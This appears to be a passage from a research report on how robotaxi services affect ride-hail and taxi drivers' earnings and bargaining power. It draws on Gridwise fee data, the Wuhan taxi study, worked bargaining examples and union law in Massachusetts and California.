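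San Francisco had the largest cut in the fee rate, from 19.0% of the rider's payment to 10.2%. This raised the driver's share from 81.0% to 89.8%, which increases pay per trip by 10.9% at the same fare. The median rider paid $16.95 at both dates. The increase would keep hourly earnings level if trips per hour fell by nearly 10%. In Atlanta, the fee rate fell from 18.4% to 13.1%, which adds about 6.5% to a driver's pay per trip at the same fare.

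Platforms also paid larger bonuses in the robotaxi cities, where the average rose 186%, from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip, compared with a 41% rise nationwide. In the same cities, a separate category that Gridwise calls incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18 per trip. Together, these payments rose by $0.70 a trip, or $1.40 an hour for a driver who completes two trips an hour.

This table brings together the changes by city.

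| City | How riders book a Waymo | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to late 2025 | Fee rate, mid-2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Waymo's app | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | Waymo's app | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | Waymo's app or Uber | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | Uber | −5.3% | no fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | Uber | not covered | no fall | −28.7% |
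| Nationwide, or rest of the country for fees | | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

San Francisco and Los Angeles are both in California, where Waymo is the main robotaxi operator, and YipitData estimates that robotaxis have about 15% of the market in each city. Yet the fee rate fell 14 times as much in San Francisco. Atlanta had the second-largest cut, even though Waymo doesn't compete with Uber there through its own app. The size of the cut therefore depends on more than whether robotaxis are present. One possible reason platforms accept a smaller share is competition for riders and drivers, which also affects drivers' bargaining position.

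Alongside the fee cuts, drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier. In Los Angeles, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

### How hourly pay and quarterly pay can move apart

A fall in hourly pay in 2025 and a rise in quarterly pay by 2026 can both be correct. Most simply, San Francisco's hourly pay may have fallen in 2025 and then recovered as the platforms reduced their fees. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* reports that gross pay per working hour also rose nationally, by 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.41. With the 1.0% national rise from the year before, that is an increase of about 8% in two years. About half of San Francisco's 16% rise may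 therefore reflect the national increase rather than local conditions, if hours there stayed the same.

Hours may well have changed. Quarterly earnings are hourly earnings multiplied by hours worked. Someone who drives 20 hours a week for 13 weeks at $22.50 an hour earns $5,850 before costs. If hourly pay falls by 5%, to $21.38, and the driver responds by working 24.4 hours a week, quarterly earnings rise by 16% to about $6,780, but the driver also puts more miles on the car.

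The opposite could have happened in Los Angeles. If hourly pay rose by 3% while drivers cut their hours by 10%, quarterly earnings would fall by about 7%. Drivers who wanted those hours would be worse off, but those who cut back because they had found better work would not.

Bonuses also complicate comparisons, because a study of base pay can find a decline where a study of gross pay finds none, as apparently happened in Austin. Many bonuses require a set number of trips, so full-time drivers collect more of them than people who drive for a few hours at the weekend. Average pay including bonuses may therefore rise while the typical part-timer's pay stays flat.

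Gridwise's pay categories may also be inconsistent. In the comparison to July 2025, incentives per trip fell by 47.1% nationwide, but in the two-year comparison, national incentive pay rose. Both can be true only if incentives almost doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026 or if Gridwise classified payments differently in the two analyses.

Finally, the average can rise because low earners leave. Suppose a city has 100 drivers, half of whom work 10 hours a week at $20 an hour and half 30 hours at $24. Over a 13-week quarter, the part-timers earn $2,600 each, the full-timers earn $9,360 each, and the average is $5,980. If 22 part-timers stop driving and everyone else earns the same as before, the average rises by 16% to about $6,930, while total earnings in the city fall by nearly 10%.

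This example uses numbers chosen to reproduce San Francisco's 16%, but it shows why average earnings among current drivers are weak evidence of how a whole workforce has fared. Drivers' total hours and total earnings in San Francisco would distinguish an improvement from a smaller pool of busier drivers.

### Uber's account

Uber said in a 2026 policy paper that utilisation and hourly earnings fell in 2025 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where its drivers competed with robotaxi-only networks. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where riders can get a robotaxi through Uber, it said that "trips are up and earnings have stayed consistent". Uber did not give the size of these changes.

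Gridwise's data match these findings for San Francisco and Los Angeles but not for Austin and Phoenix, where they show hourly pay falling by 5.3% and 3.8% in the year to July 2025. The difference had narrowed by late 2025, when hourly gross pay was almost unchanged in Phoenix and had not fallen in Austin or Atlanta, though Austin's hourly base pay was still down.

The two companies also count different work, since Uber tracks only time spent on its own app while Gridwise's records include Lyft trips. A rider in Austin who wants a Waymo has to open Uber, so Uber could gain riders from Lyft. Uber's drivers might then earn as much as before while Lyft's drivers earn less. Uber's reported trip growth may also include robotaxi rides, which earn its drivers nothing.

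Steady pay can also result from fewer drivers. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that Khosrowshahi said in June Uber was recruiting fewer human drivers in Atlanta and Austin. Fewer new drivers would leave more trips for current ones. That would hide some displacement, since models in which drivers can freely enter and leave predict that hours fall more than hourly pay.

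Drivers in Atlanta dispute Uber's account. Their union says that incomes have fallen, but it has no combined data, only anecdotes and earnings screenshots that members share in a WhatsApp group. A union representative told Axios that the cost of petrol, insurance and maintenance could also have contributed. Higher costs reduce take-home pay but not the gross earnings that Uber and Gridwise measure, so take-home pay could have fallen even if Uber is right about gross earnings.

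The city comparison supports Uber's case for hybrid networks, but the paper does not give the size of the changes, the dates or the definition of earnings in the hybrid cities, so nobody outside the company can check whether "consistent" means unchanged to within 1% or 5%.

### Other explanations for the American figures

A simple difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the national change in pay from the change in a robotaxi city. In Los Angeles, hourly pay fell by 3.7% in the year to late 2025 while national pay rose by 1.8%, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. This measures the effect of robotaxis only if pay in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the national trend.

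Researchers normally check that assumption by comparing trends from before the change they are studying. Gridwise's published comparisons start in early 2024, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix, so they can't be used for this check in those cities. Gridwise's national pay series goes back to 2019, so its older records might make the check possible. Pay before and after Waymo's arrival is easier to compare in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo joined Uber's app in March and June 2025. Those are also the two cities where hourly gross pay did not fall in late 2025. That could mean that a small fleet on a shared app does little harm to pay, or that Uber's slower recruitment protected pay.

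The national average is also a poor match for these cities because it includes suburbs and small towns whose economies have little in common with central San Francisco's. If it includes the robotaxi cities too, it understates the difference between them and everywhere else.

Problems specific to Los Angeles may affect drivers' earnings there. The University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. People who work in entertainment reported financial strain, and only a small minority of respondents used services such as Waymo. Trouble in the entertainment industry could both reduce demand for rides and push more people into driving. The small number of users doesn't rule out an effect from Waymo, because a few frequent riders can account for many trips and its service area covers only part of the county.

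The difference in platform fees between robotaxi cities and other cities may also partly reflect the types of rides people ordered. Premium services, such as larger or more comfortable cars, rose from 14.0% to 20.1% of Uber's trips nationwide between mid-2024 and mid-2026, and from 6.1% to 8.8% of Lyft's. Gridwise thinks this shift probably raised platform fees. If premium rides grew more slowly in the robotaxi cities, fees would probably have risen less there even if the platforms charged the same fee for the same ride everywhere.

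Gridwise has commercial reasons to publish these findings. It advertises to investors that estimates based on its data came closer to Uber's reported results than Wall Street forecasts did, and it offers the data to robotaxi operators in *Build and optimize your AV fleet operations with actionable insights*. Because it has customers on several sides, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate or minimise drivers' losses, but it gains from findings that attract attention. Gridwise says its comparisons can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors.

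The sample is a larger concern than bias towards either side. Drivers who track their earnings in an app are probably more committed than average. They may be better at finding good trips and less likely to quit when pay falls. Drivers who quit also stop producing records, so the sample misses some of the people robotaxis have hurt most.

### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Yu et al. studied Wuhan, where Baidu's Apollo Go service competes with taxis. Using difference-in-differences on more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers' income, they estimated that robotaxis reduced average daily income by 10.9% in the short run. They think this was probably due to lower demand for taxis.

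This is the most direct estimate available, but it is large for the number of robotaxis in the city. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that Wuhan had around 400 Apollo Go vehicles, according to China Services Info, which also reports that one of these cars took up to 20 rides in a day, about as many as an ordinary taxi. At that rate, the whole fleet would have provided 8,000 rides a day. Wuhan had 18,000 licensed taxis, according to the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*, and at the same rate they would provide 360,000.

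Even if every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, taxis would have lost only about 2% of their rides. A 10.9% loss would be about 39,000 rides a day, almost five times what 400 robotaxis could carry. Many passengers would otherwise have used one of the city's tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars, so taxis would have lost even fewer rides to robotaxis.

Several things could narrow it. Robotaxis served only part of the city, so taxi drivers who worked in those districts could have lost far more than the average. Apollo Go was also much cheaper than a taxi. Zhang and Zhou (2024) paid 5.1 yuan for a 12-kilometre ride that would have cost 29 yuan in a regular taxi (*Baidu’s Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges*). Discounts that large could force taxi drivers to accept cheaper app orders and earn less on the trips they kept. The robotaxi fleet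 may also have grown during the study period.

Robotaxis may also reduce drivers' earnings by slowing traffic. Fortune (2024) describes complaints from Wuhan residents that Apollo Go cars drove too cautiously and caused jams. A taxi driver stuck behind a slow robotaxi completes fewer trips, even if no passengers switch to robotaxis. This effect would shrink as the cars improved.

Alternatively, the estimate may include some of the effect of China's surplus of drivers, which was pushing down hourly earnings across the country in 2024. A good comparison group would remove this national decline, but it would not remove the extra decline in Wuhan if the surplus was worse there than elsewhere.

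Taxi drivers in other cities are an imperfect comparison group because they don't share Wuhan's local economy. Drivers in parts of Wuhan without robotaxis are imperfect too, because some displaced drivers would move into their districts and compete for their passengers. This would lower the comparison group's income, so the estimated effect of robotaxis on drivers' income would be too small.

Yu et al. also surveyed taxi drivers and found that robotaxis increased their working hours and job stress, reduced their job satisfaction and led them to look for other work. If drivers did work longer, their hourly income fell by more than their daily income. If hours rose by 10%, a 10.9% fall in daily income would mean a 19% fall in hourly income. The survey is weaker evidence than the income records, because taxi drivers had publicly complained about Apollo Go and had a reason to blame it for problems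 with other causes.

The Wuhan result does not apply easily to American cities, because Apollo Go charged a small fraction of the taxi fare in 2024, while Waymo still cost more than Uber in San Francisco in the winter of 2025–26. The study is therefore better evidence of how heavily subsidised robotaxis affect taxi drivers than of how Waymo has affected gig drivers so far. It may become more relevant to the United States if Waymo and Tesla start to compete on price.

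### Data that would isolate the effect

Because robotaxi companies expand their service areas in steps, researchers can separate the effect of robotaxis on drivers' earnings from other influences. They could follow individual drivers for several months before and after each expansion, and compare those who usually worked in the new area with those in areas that robotaxis reached later.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* uses this kind of design to study a different change on Lyft, which included an earnings guarantee. It compares affected drivers with drivers the change had not yet reached, giving more weight to those who resembled the affected drivers. Hourly earnings rose by between 18.1% and 80.6%, but the effects tapered off over the following weeks. A study of robotaxis would also need to follow drivers long enough to see whether early losses shrink as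 some drivers leave.

Two problems would remain. Companies often expand where demand is already strong, so drivers there might have done well anyway. Drivers can also move to other parts of the city, which spreads the losses into the comparison areas. Comparing whole cities would reduce the second problem but leave only a handful of cases.

Sudden interruptions to robotaxi service could help measure its effect on drivers' pay because operators don't choose their timing to suit the market. If robotaxis had been taking longer trips from human drivers, hourly pay on those trips should have risen in Waymo's cities, relative to similar places without robotaxis, after Waymo suspended freeway rides in November 2026. By the same reasoning, relative pay should have fallen when the earlier freeway pause ended in late July.

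California already publishes some of the necessary data. The state counts in Hubbard show how many rides Waymo completed each month, but researchers would need counts by neighbourhood and hour to measure how much competition each driver faced. They would also need to match those counts with earnings, and no single company has all the records for that. Uber and Lyft each have records of all their drivers' work on one app, while Gridwise has records from several apps but only for its own users.

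The most useful dataset would link a driver's work across apps and keep people in the sample after they quit. It would record online hours, trips, fares, fees, bonuses, tips and car costs separately, since a lower platform fee can hide a loss of trips. Uber says it plans to support independent, market-specific research. This research would help if the researchers could publish unfavourable results and check the company's data against another source.

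### A comparison with freelance work

Automation's effects on people paid by the job are better measured on freelance platforms, because generative AI tools reached the whole market on known dates. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to ChatGPT after its release in November 2022. Those in the more exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, and a strong record on the platform did not protect them. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that postings for jobs prone to automation fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Both studies measured the effects of early models that were much less capable than those of 2026. Freelancers can also use AI to take on more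 or different work, whereas gig drivers cannot use a Waymo to complete more trips.

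## Drivers' bargaining position

Robotaxis can change both how many trips drivers get and how platforms and drivers split the rider's payment. The split depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would have if the two did not deal with each other. A platform that can send a robotaxi loses less when a driver refuses a trip. But a platform that has no robotaxis and competes with a robotaxi-only network such as Waymo's may need its drivers more than before and pay more to keep them.

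### What a refused trip costs the platform

Take the $15 trip from the earlier examples, for which the driver receives $11.25 and the platform keeps $3.75. Suppose the driver would do it for as little as $7.50, made up of $3 for the car and $4.50 for half an hour that could earn $9 an hour elsewhere. If the driver refuses and nobody else is free, the rider cancels and the platform earns nothing. The trip therefore creates a gain of $7.50 for the two sides to share. Bargaining models often assume that they share it equally:

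*driver's pay = driver's minimum + ½ × (fare − driver's minimum − platform's outside option)*

This gives the driver $11.25, the same as before.

Now suppose the platform owns robotaxis, and there is a 25% chance that one will become free before the rider gives up. The platform would keep about $14.30 from a robotaxi ride after electricity and remote help, so its outside option of waiting for a robotaxi is worth about $3.58. The driver's pay falls to $9.46. If the chance rose above 52%, the platform would earn more on average by waiting for a robotaxi than by paying the driver's minimum.

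Most of Uber's robotaxi rides use other companies' cars, which weakens this effect. If Uber kept 25% of the fare on those rides too, its outside option would be worth 94 cents and the driver would get $10.78.

In the opposite case, the platform has no robotaxis and competes with Waymo. A rider who can't get a car may switch to Waymo for later trips as well. If those trips would have brought the platform $2 in fees, a driver's refusal leaves it $2 worse off, and the driver's pay rises to $12.25.

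| Platform's position | Platform's outside option | Driver's pay | Fee rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robotaxis in the city | $0 | $11.25 | 25% |
| Owns robotaxis | $3.58 | $9.46 | 37% |
| Sends a partner's robotaxis | $0.94 | $10.78 | 28% |
| No robotaxis, but a robotaxi-only rival | −$2.00 | $12.25 | 18% |

Robotaxis also worsen drivers' outside options. For many drivers, the best alternative to an Uber trip is a Lyft trip, and robotaxis take riders from both. If the minimum the driver would accept fell by $2 in the last row, pay would drop back to $11.25, erasing the gain.

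Drivers and platforms don't negotiate each fare, so the example shows only which way pay should move as platforms try to attract enough drivers.

### Comparing the example with actual fees

On this reasoning, fee rates should fall where Waymo competes through its own app and hold steady or rise where Uber can send a Waymo itself. The cuts in the two years to mid-2026 don't follow this pattern. San Francisco had the largest, with the median fee falling from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, according to Gridwise, but Los Angeles had the smallest, and Austin and Atlanta had substantial cuts. The simple average fall was about 25% for San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo uses its own app, and 24% for Austin and Atlanta, where Uber sends Waymos. The way riders book a Waymo therefore explains little of the size of the cuts.

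Several things could explain the cuts in Austin and Atlanta. Gridwise's records include Lyft, which has no Waymos to send in either city. Tesla runs its own robotaxi service in Austin. Waymo plans to launch its own app in Atlanta in early 2028, according to Axios, so Uber may want to keep drivers it expects to need later. But Uber says it is recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, which a company short of drivers would be unlikely to do.

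Lower insurance costs could explain part of the fall in the fee rate in California. *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) describes a deal in which lawmakers gave drivers the right to unionise and cut the insurance that platforms must carry against underinsured motorists. Cheaper insurance would let platforms keep less of each fare without losing profit. The union campaign may also have encouraged platforms to treat drivers better. But both changes applied statewide, so neither explains why the fee rate fell so much more in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, and neither applies to Atlanta.

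Waymo has sold driverless rides for longer in San Francisco, which may have given the platforms more time to respond. The fee data are consistent with a robotaxi-only rival helping drivers bargain, but they clearly support this in only one of the two cities with such a rival.

### One offer at a time

Drivers can decline offers they dislike. California protects this right through Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that classified app drivers as contractors. Platforms there can't require drivers to accept any particular request or stop them from working for other apps between trips, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025).

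The platform needs only one driver to accept an offer. Suppose each nearby driver has a 30% chance of accepting a low offer. The chance that at least one accepts is 51% with two drivers nearby and 83% with five. When robotaxis leave more drivers waiting on the same streets, a low offer is therefore more likely to be accepted.

Platforms make each driver a separate offer, so they can pay different amounts for similar trips, and drivers don't see what others get. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns and colleagues (2025) worked with British drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets pay trip by trip. After the change, drivers earned less and Uber kept a larger share. Pay became less predictable, gaps between drivers widened, and drivers spent more time waiting for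 work.

This kind of comparison can't rule out other causes, such as more people driving, which would also lengthen waits. But Britain had no commercial robotaxis at the time, so drivers' pay can evidently worsen without them.

Drivers also have trouble finding out how much the platform keeps. Andy Méndez, a coordinator with the App Drivers Union in Massachusetts, said platforms now keep 70% to 75% of the fare (Marinelli, 2026, *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract*). Drivers interviewed in 2024 described shares of between 50% and 65%, while Gridwise's median for San Francisco is about 10%. Differences between cities don't easily explain such a wide gap. Platforms' shares vary by trip, drivers probably remember the worst trips, and the figures may treat insurance and government charges differently.

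The union wants drivers to receive 80% of the fare, but by Gridwise's figures the median San Francisco driver already receives almost 90%. An 80% share would therefore help mainly on trips where the platform keeps most of the money, and nobody outside the companies knows how common those are. *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026) lists a lack of pay transparency among the reasons drivers in the state organised.

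Even with a clear pay rate, the platform would still control how many trips each driver gets. If a contract raised pay per trip by 10% but the platform's dispatch rules cut trips from 2 to 1.8 an hour, hourly earnings would fall by 1%. The platform can also close a driver's account. In *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026), union officials said drivers had lost access because they shared a name with someone else or failed a photo check after shaving. Lyft replied that drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns.

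### What drivers can negotiate in Massachusetts and California

American labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors, who may also break antitrust law if they agree on prices. Massachusetts and California have created bargaining systems for app drivers, with antitrust exemptions. Illinois has also passed a law that lets app drivers unionise, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

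Massachusetts is further ahead. Voters approved its driver union law in November 2024, and the state certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026. Solis reports that the union has more than 70,000 members, and the union says a contract would cover about 100,000 drivers (Forry, 2026, *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract*). The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act giving transportation network drivers the option to form a union* (2024) requires platforms to negotiate over "wages, hours, or terms and conditions of work" and hand over relevant information. The two sides produce recommendations for the whole industry, which take effect only if the state approves them.

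Talks began in August 2026. By mid-November, the two sides had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about deactivations. They had not yet discussed pay, though the union planned to present its demands that week. Besides the 80% share, it wants payment for time and mileage.

In a 2024 legal settlement, Uber and Lyft agreed to pay Massachusetts drivers at least $32.50 an hour for the time they spend driving to a pickup and carrying a passenger. If that makes up 70% of a driver's time online, the driver is guaranteed $22.75 per hour online. If robotaxis took enough trips to reduce the share to 60%, the guarantee would fall to $19.50 without any change in the minimum rate.

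Mileage also matters because a trip can pay more than the hourly floor and still leave the driver little after car expenses. One union leader, Victoria Acosta, told Marinelli that a 30-minute, 20-mile trip now pays $18. That is $36 an hour, which is above the floor. But at the earlier estimate of 71 cents per paid mile, the car would cost about $14, leaving less than $4 for half an hour's work. Freeway miles probably cost less than that, but the driver would still keep only a small part of the payment.

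California's Public Employment Relations Board certified the California Gig Workers Union on 9 September 2026. The certification affects about 800,000 drivers, according to *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification* (Kreidler, 2026). The union needed support from 30% of active drivers. The law counts drivers as active if, in the past six months, they completed at least the median number of rides among drivers with 20 or more. About half of the drivers on the list meet that threshold, so signatures from roughly 15% of the list could be enough. Having few signatures may make it harder for the union to show that drivers would join a strike it called.

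The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) requires platforms to bargain over earnings, benefits and other conditions, including deactivations. If talks fail, an arbitrator can impose terms on deactivation appeals, paid leave and the trip information drivers receive. The arbitrator can only recommend pay above the Proposition 22 minimum, and the companies may refuse. The union therefore has the least legal power over pay, the issue that mattered most to the drivers Leathley interviewed.

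The process could also take a long time. If there is no agreement, either side must wait 210 days after bargaining starts before asking the state to order mediation. If mediation, arbitration and the state's review then took their full time, a contract would be imposed about 16 months after talks began. That would have been January 2028 if talks had begun on the day of certification, but it would now be later because the union is surveying drivers first. Waymo hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, so the companies could be in a much stronger bargaining position by the time an arbitrator rules.

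Kreidler doubts that the union will win a contract quickly, pointing to Starbucks and Amazon, whose workers unionised without reaching a first agreement. The article's publisher, Capital & Main, receives money from the Service Employees International Union, whose local branches formed the California union. Rideshare Drivers United, a separate drivers' group, is more critical. In *AB 1340 Giveaway!*, it objected that the companies gained insurance relief worth millions while drivers got no guaranteed raise. In August 2026, it argued in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* that drivers would need "much more than bargaining" to win real changes.

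### Whether robotaxis can be a bargaining subject

California's law makes it hard for a contract to limit robotaxis. Each company keeps "exclusive control" over its product, pricing, algorithm, operations and service areas, and an agreement may not prevent it from using that control. A cap on robotaxis, or a rule that human drivers get trips first, would probably conflict with this. The state board reviews every agreement for prohibited terms, so it might reject such a clause even if Uber and Lyft accepted it, though nobody has tested this yet.

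The union has more room to negotiate over the consequences of robotaxis than over the decision to deploy them. Federal law makes a similar distinction for employees. In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, but must bargain over the effects on workers. California's drivers could ask for guaranteed earnings when robotaxis join an app, although an arbitrator could not impose that guarantee. They might do better to ask for a fund for driver benefits and services, because the law lets an arbitrator make binding decisions on company contributions to such a fund. Whether the fund could pay for retraining is unclear.

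Waymo's own app is outside the system because the law covers only companies that connect riders with people driving personal vehicles, and only for those drivers. A contract that raised pay would therefore raise costs for Uber and Lyft but not for their main robotaxi rival, which gives those two companies a strong argument against large raises. Modelling by Castro and Frazelle also suggests that higher wages could lead a platform to buy more robotaxis.

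The Massachusetts law uses broader language that could cover the effects of robotaxis on drivers' work. The App Drivers Union is trying to use that language, and its demands include limits on driverless taxis, according to Forry. The duty to provide information could also help the union. If Uber added robotaxis in Boston, the union could ask how the software divides trips between robotaxis and human drivers, and argue that it needs the answer to negotiate over pay.

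### Groups that go to lawmakers instead

Georgia has no bargaining law for app drivers, so the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union can't make Uber negotiate. The union has instead taken its demands to the city council, the airport and state lawmakers. Axios reports that it wants a ban on airport pickups by robotaxis, limits on fleet size, more public data, and a fee on robotaxi rides to pay for a driver transition fund.

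Uber says it supports a managed mix of human drivers and robotaxis and a plan to help displaced workers. Its chief executive has said that drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". Waymo has offered to create a $20 million support fund and argues that robotaxis will create new jobs. Neither company has accepted a limit on the number of robotaxis. Georgia law broadly permits driverless vehicles, so Atlanta has few ways to impose one.

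The Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, have focused on laws that keep a person in the vehicle. They backed California bills to require trained human operators in driverless heavy trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, a Boston branch rallied with the App Drivers Union and transit workers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Waymo has been mapping streets (Wilkins, 2026, *After Uber Destroyed Taxi Cabs, Drivers Now Face the Existential Threat*). The groups also warned a committee about the economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). One of the protesting drivers had run a taxi until Uber took the business.

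The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which opposes robotaxis in the city, represents both taxi and app drivers. It can therefore avoid a problem that weakened taxi drivers a decade ago, when the app drivers taking their trips were organised separately or not at all.

In Britain, the GMB, a general union that Uber has recognised since 2021, adopted a policy on robotaxis at its June 2026 conference. It calls for laws to protect drivers' jobs and earnings, a levy on operators to pay for a transition fund, and a legal right for workers to be consulted before employers automate their tasks. Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026) reports the claim that more than 300,000 private hire drivers' jobs are at risk. That is close to the number of people licensed for private hire work in England, so it is better read as a count of everyone exposed than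 as a forecast of losses. On the same day, Wayve, a British self-driving company, said it would carry its first paying passengers that summer.

Platforms sometimes side with unions against robotaxi companies. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes one such alliance to Uber's concern about Waymo. Steinhorn (2026), a former Uber employee, describes the company courting the taxi industry for the same reason in *Uber’s About-Face*. Both examples fit the case in which a robotaxi-only rival makes drivers more valuable to a platform, here as political allies. But Uber also offers robotaxis through its own app, so it shares drivers' interests only when the robotaxis belong to a competitor.

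### Strikes when robotaxis are running

A strike puts pressure on a platform by leaving riders without cars. Suppose a city has 100,000 daily trips, with human drivers carrying 85,000 and robotaxis 15,000, roughly the split in San Francisco. If half the drivers log off for a day, 42,500 trips lose their driver. If robotaxis can carry 50% more rides than usual, they would pick up 7,500 of those trips, or 18%. If robotaxis normally carried half of all trips, a strike by half the drivers would affect 25,000 trips, and robotaxis could cover all of them by carrying 50% more rides.

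How much a strike hurts a platform depends on whose robotaxis replace the striking drivers. In San Francisco, many stranded riders would open Waymo's app, so Uber and Lyft would still lose their fees. Some might not return, which would hurt drivers after the strike ended. In Atlanta, Uber would collect a fee on each Waymo ride that replaced a striking driver's trip, so a strike there would cost it less.

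In January 2017, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance stopped airport pickups for an hour to protest President Trump's travel ban, while Uber kept operating and announced that it had switched off surge pricing. Many riders saw this as strike-breaking and deleted the app. Robotaxi companies could face a similar backlash for operating during a strike, but they would not depend on drivers who could join it, as Uber did.

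Most strikes by app drivers have taken place before robotaxis arrived in their city. Striking drivers jammed Nashville's airport over the Labor Day weekend in 2024, well before Waymo served the city. Drivers in several US cities stopped work on 14 February 2024, and KQED shows members of Rideshare Drivers United protesting in Los Angeles that day, weeks before Waymo began regular service there. The 2026 protests about robotaxis have been rallies rather than strikes. *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (95.5 WSB, 2026) describes one in July where drivers circulated a petition for tighter regulation. *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that thousands of drivers joined the contract rally in Boston in November, but the city has no commercial robotaxi service. The effect of robotaxis on a strike can therefore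 only be predicted so far.

Massachusetts law bars platforms from locking drivers out during a dispute, and defines a lockout as refusing drivers normal access to the app. A platform that uses both drivers and robotaxis could leave every driver logged in but send most trips to the robotaxis. The state would then have to decide whether drivers still had normal access.

Drivers can probably disrupt service most at airports, because trips there are long, valuable and concentrated in one place. That may be one reason the Atlanta union wants to keep robotaxis out of the city's airport. Since Waymo suspended freeway rides in November 2026, human drivers have faced less competition for many airport trips, which should make an airport strike more effective until those rides resume.

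## How drivers respond: working longer, leaving or never starting

Most drivers who lose trips respond individually, not through a union or a strike. Some work longer to make up the lost income, others quit, and some people who might have become drivers never start. No published study seems to have tracked these choices among gig drivers in a city with robotaxis. The closest evidence comes from truck drivers who had heard about robotaxis, and from taxi drivers and telephone operators who faced earlier technologies.

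### What each response does to the figures

Suppose 1,000 drivers each work 20 hours a week and share 40,000 weekly trips that pay $11.25 each. They earn $22.50 an hour, or $450 a week, before car costs. Robotaxis then take 4,000 of those trips.

| Response | Hourly pay before costs | Weekly pay per driver | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | $20.25 | $405 | 1,000 |
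| Everyone works 11% longer | $18.23 | $405 | 1,000 |
| 100 drivers leave | $22.50 | $450 | 900 |
| 100 fewer people start | $22.50 | $450 | 900 |

One driver could get back to $450 by working about 22 hours instead of 20. If all drivers do this, they share the same 36,000 trips over more hours, so hourly pay falls further and nobody's weekly pay rises. Each driver also spends up to $13 more a week on the car.

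The last two rows look the same in city totals, but different people bear the loss. A dataset that follows individual drivers would record the 100 who left but not the 100 who never started.

When turnover is high, a workforce can shrink quickly just because fewer people join. In a city with 10,000 drivers, where half leave each year and 5,000 join, a 40% drop in sign-ups would reduce the total to 8,000 after one year and 7,000 after two, even if no driver left because of robotaxis. Uber's slower recruitment in Atlanta and Austin has the same effect, though there the company made the choice, rather than would-be drivers.

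### Truck drivers who had heard about robotaxis

Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, tested whether news of driverless taxis discouraged people from driving heavy trucks. Robotaxis can't replace truck drivers, and self-driving trucks were still rare, so any response would come from what people expected to happen later.

The starting point is a condition for staying in an occupation:

*current wage ÷ (r + δ) ≥ other wage ÷ r − switching cost*

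Here *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of displacement as the worker sees it. Each side is the present value of a lifetime of wages, or what that income is worth today. Suppose truck driving pays $50,000 a year, another job pays $45,000 and the interest rate is 4%. With no risk, truck driving is worth $1.25 million and the other job $1.125 million. A 1% yearly risk lowers the value of truck driving to $1 million. An experienced driver would then stay only if switching cost at least $125,000. A newcomer has no switching cost and would choose the other job.

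Salman first tested this idea in California, using yearly counts of active licences in each zip code. Tractor-trailer drivers need a Class A commercial licence. After Waymo reached a zip code, the Class A share of licences fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point relative to zip codes in the same county without Waymo, a large drop given that the state average was only 2.8%. The shares in both groups of zip codes had moved together before Waymo arrived. But Waymo chose where to operate, and truck drivers may have been leaving those areas as living there became more expensive.

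New York State had no robotaxi service, which largely avoids this problem. Salman used a Facebook index of friendships between places to estimate how strongly each New York zip code was connected to areas where Waymo was operating. Those areas were suburbs of Phoenix from 2017, San Francisco from 2021 and central Phoenix from 2022. The outcome was the Class A share of all licences issued in the following year, including renewals.

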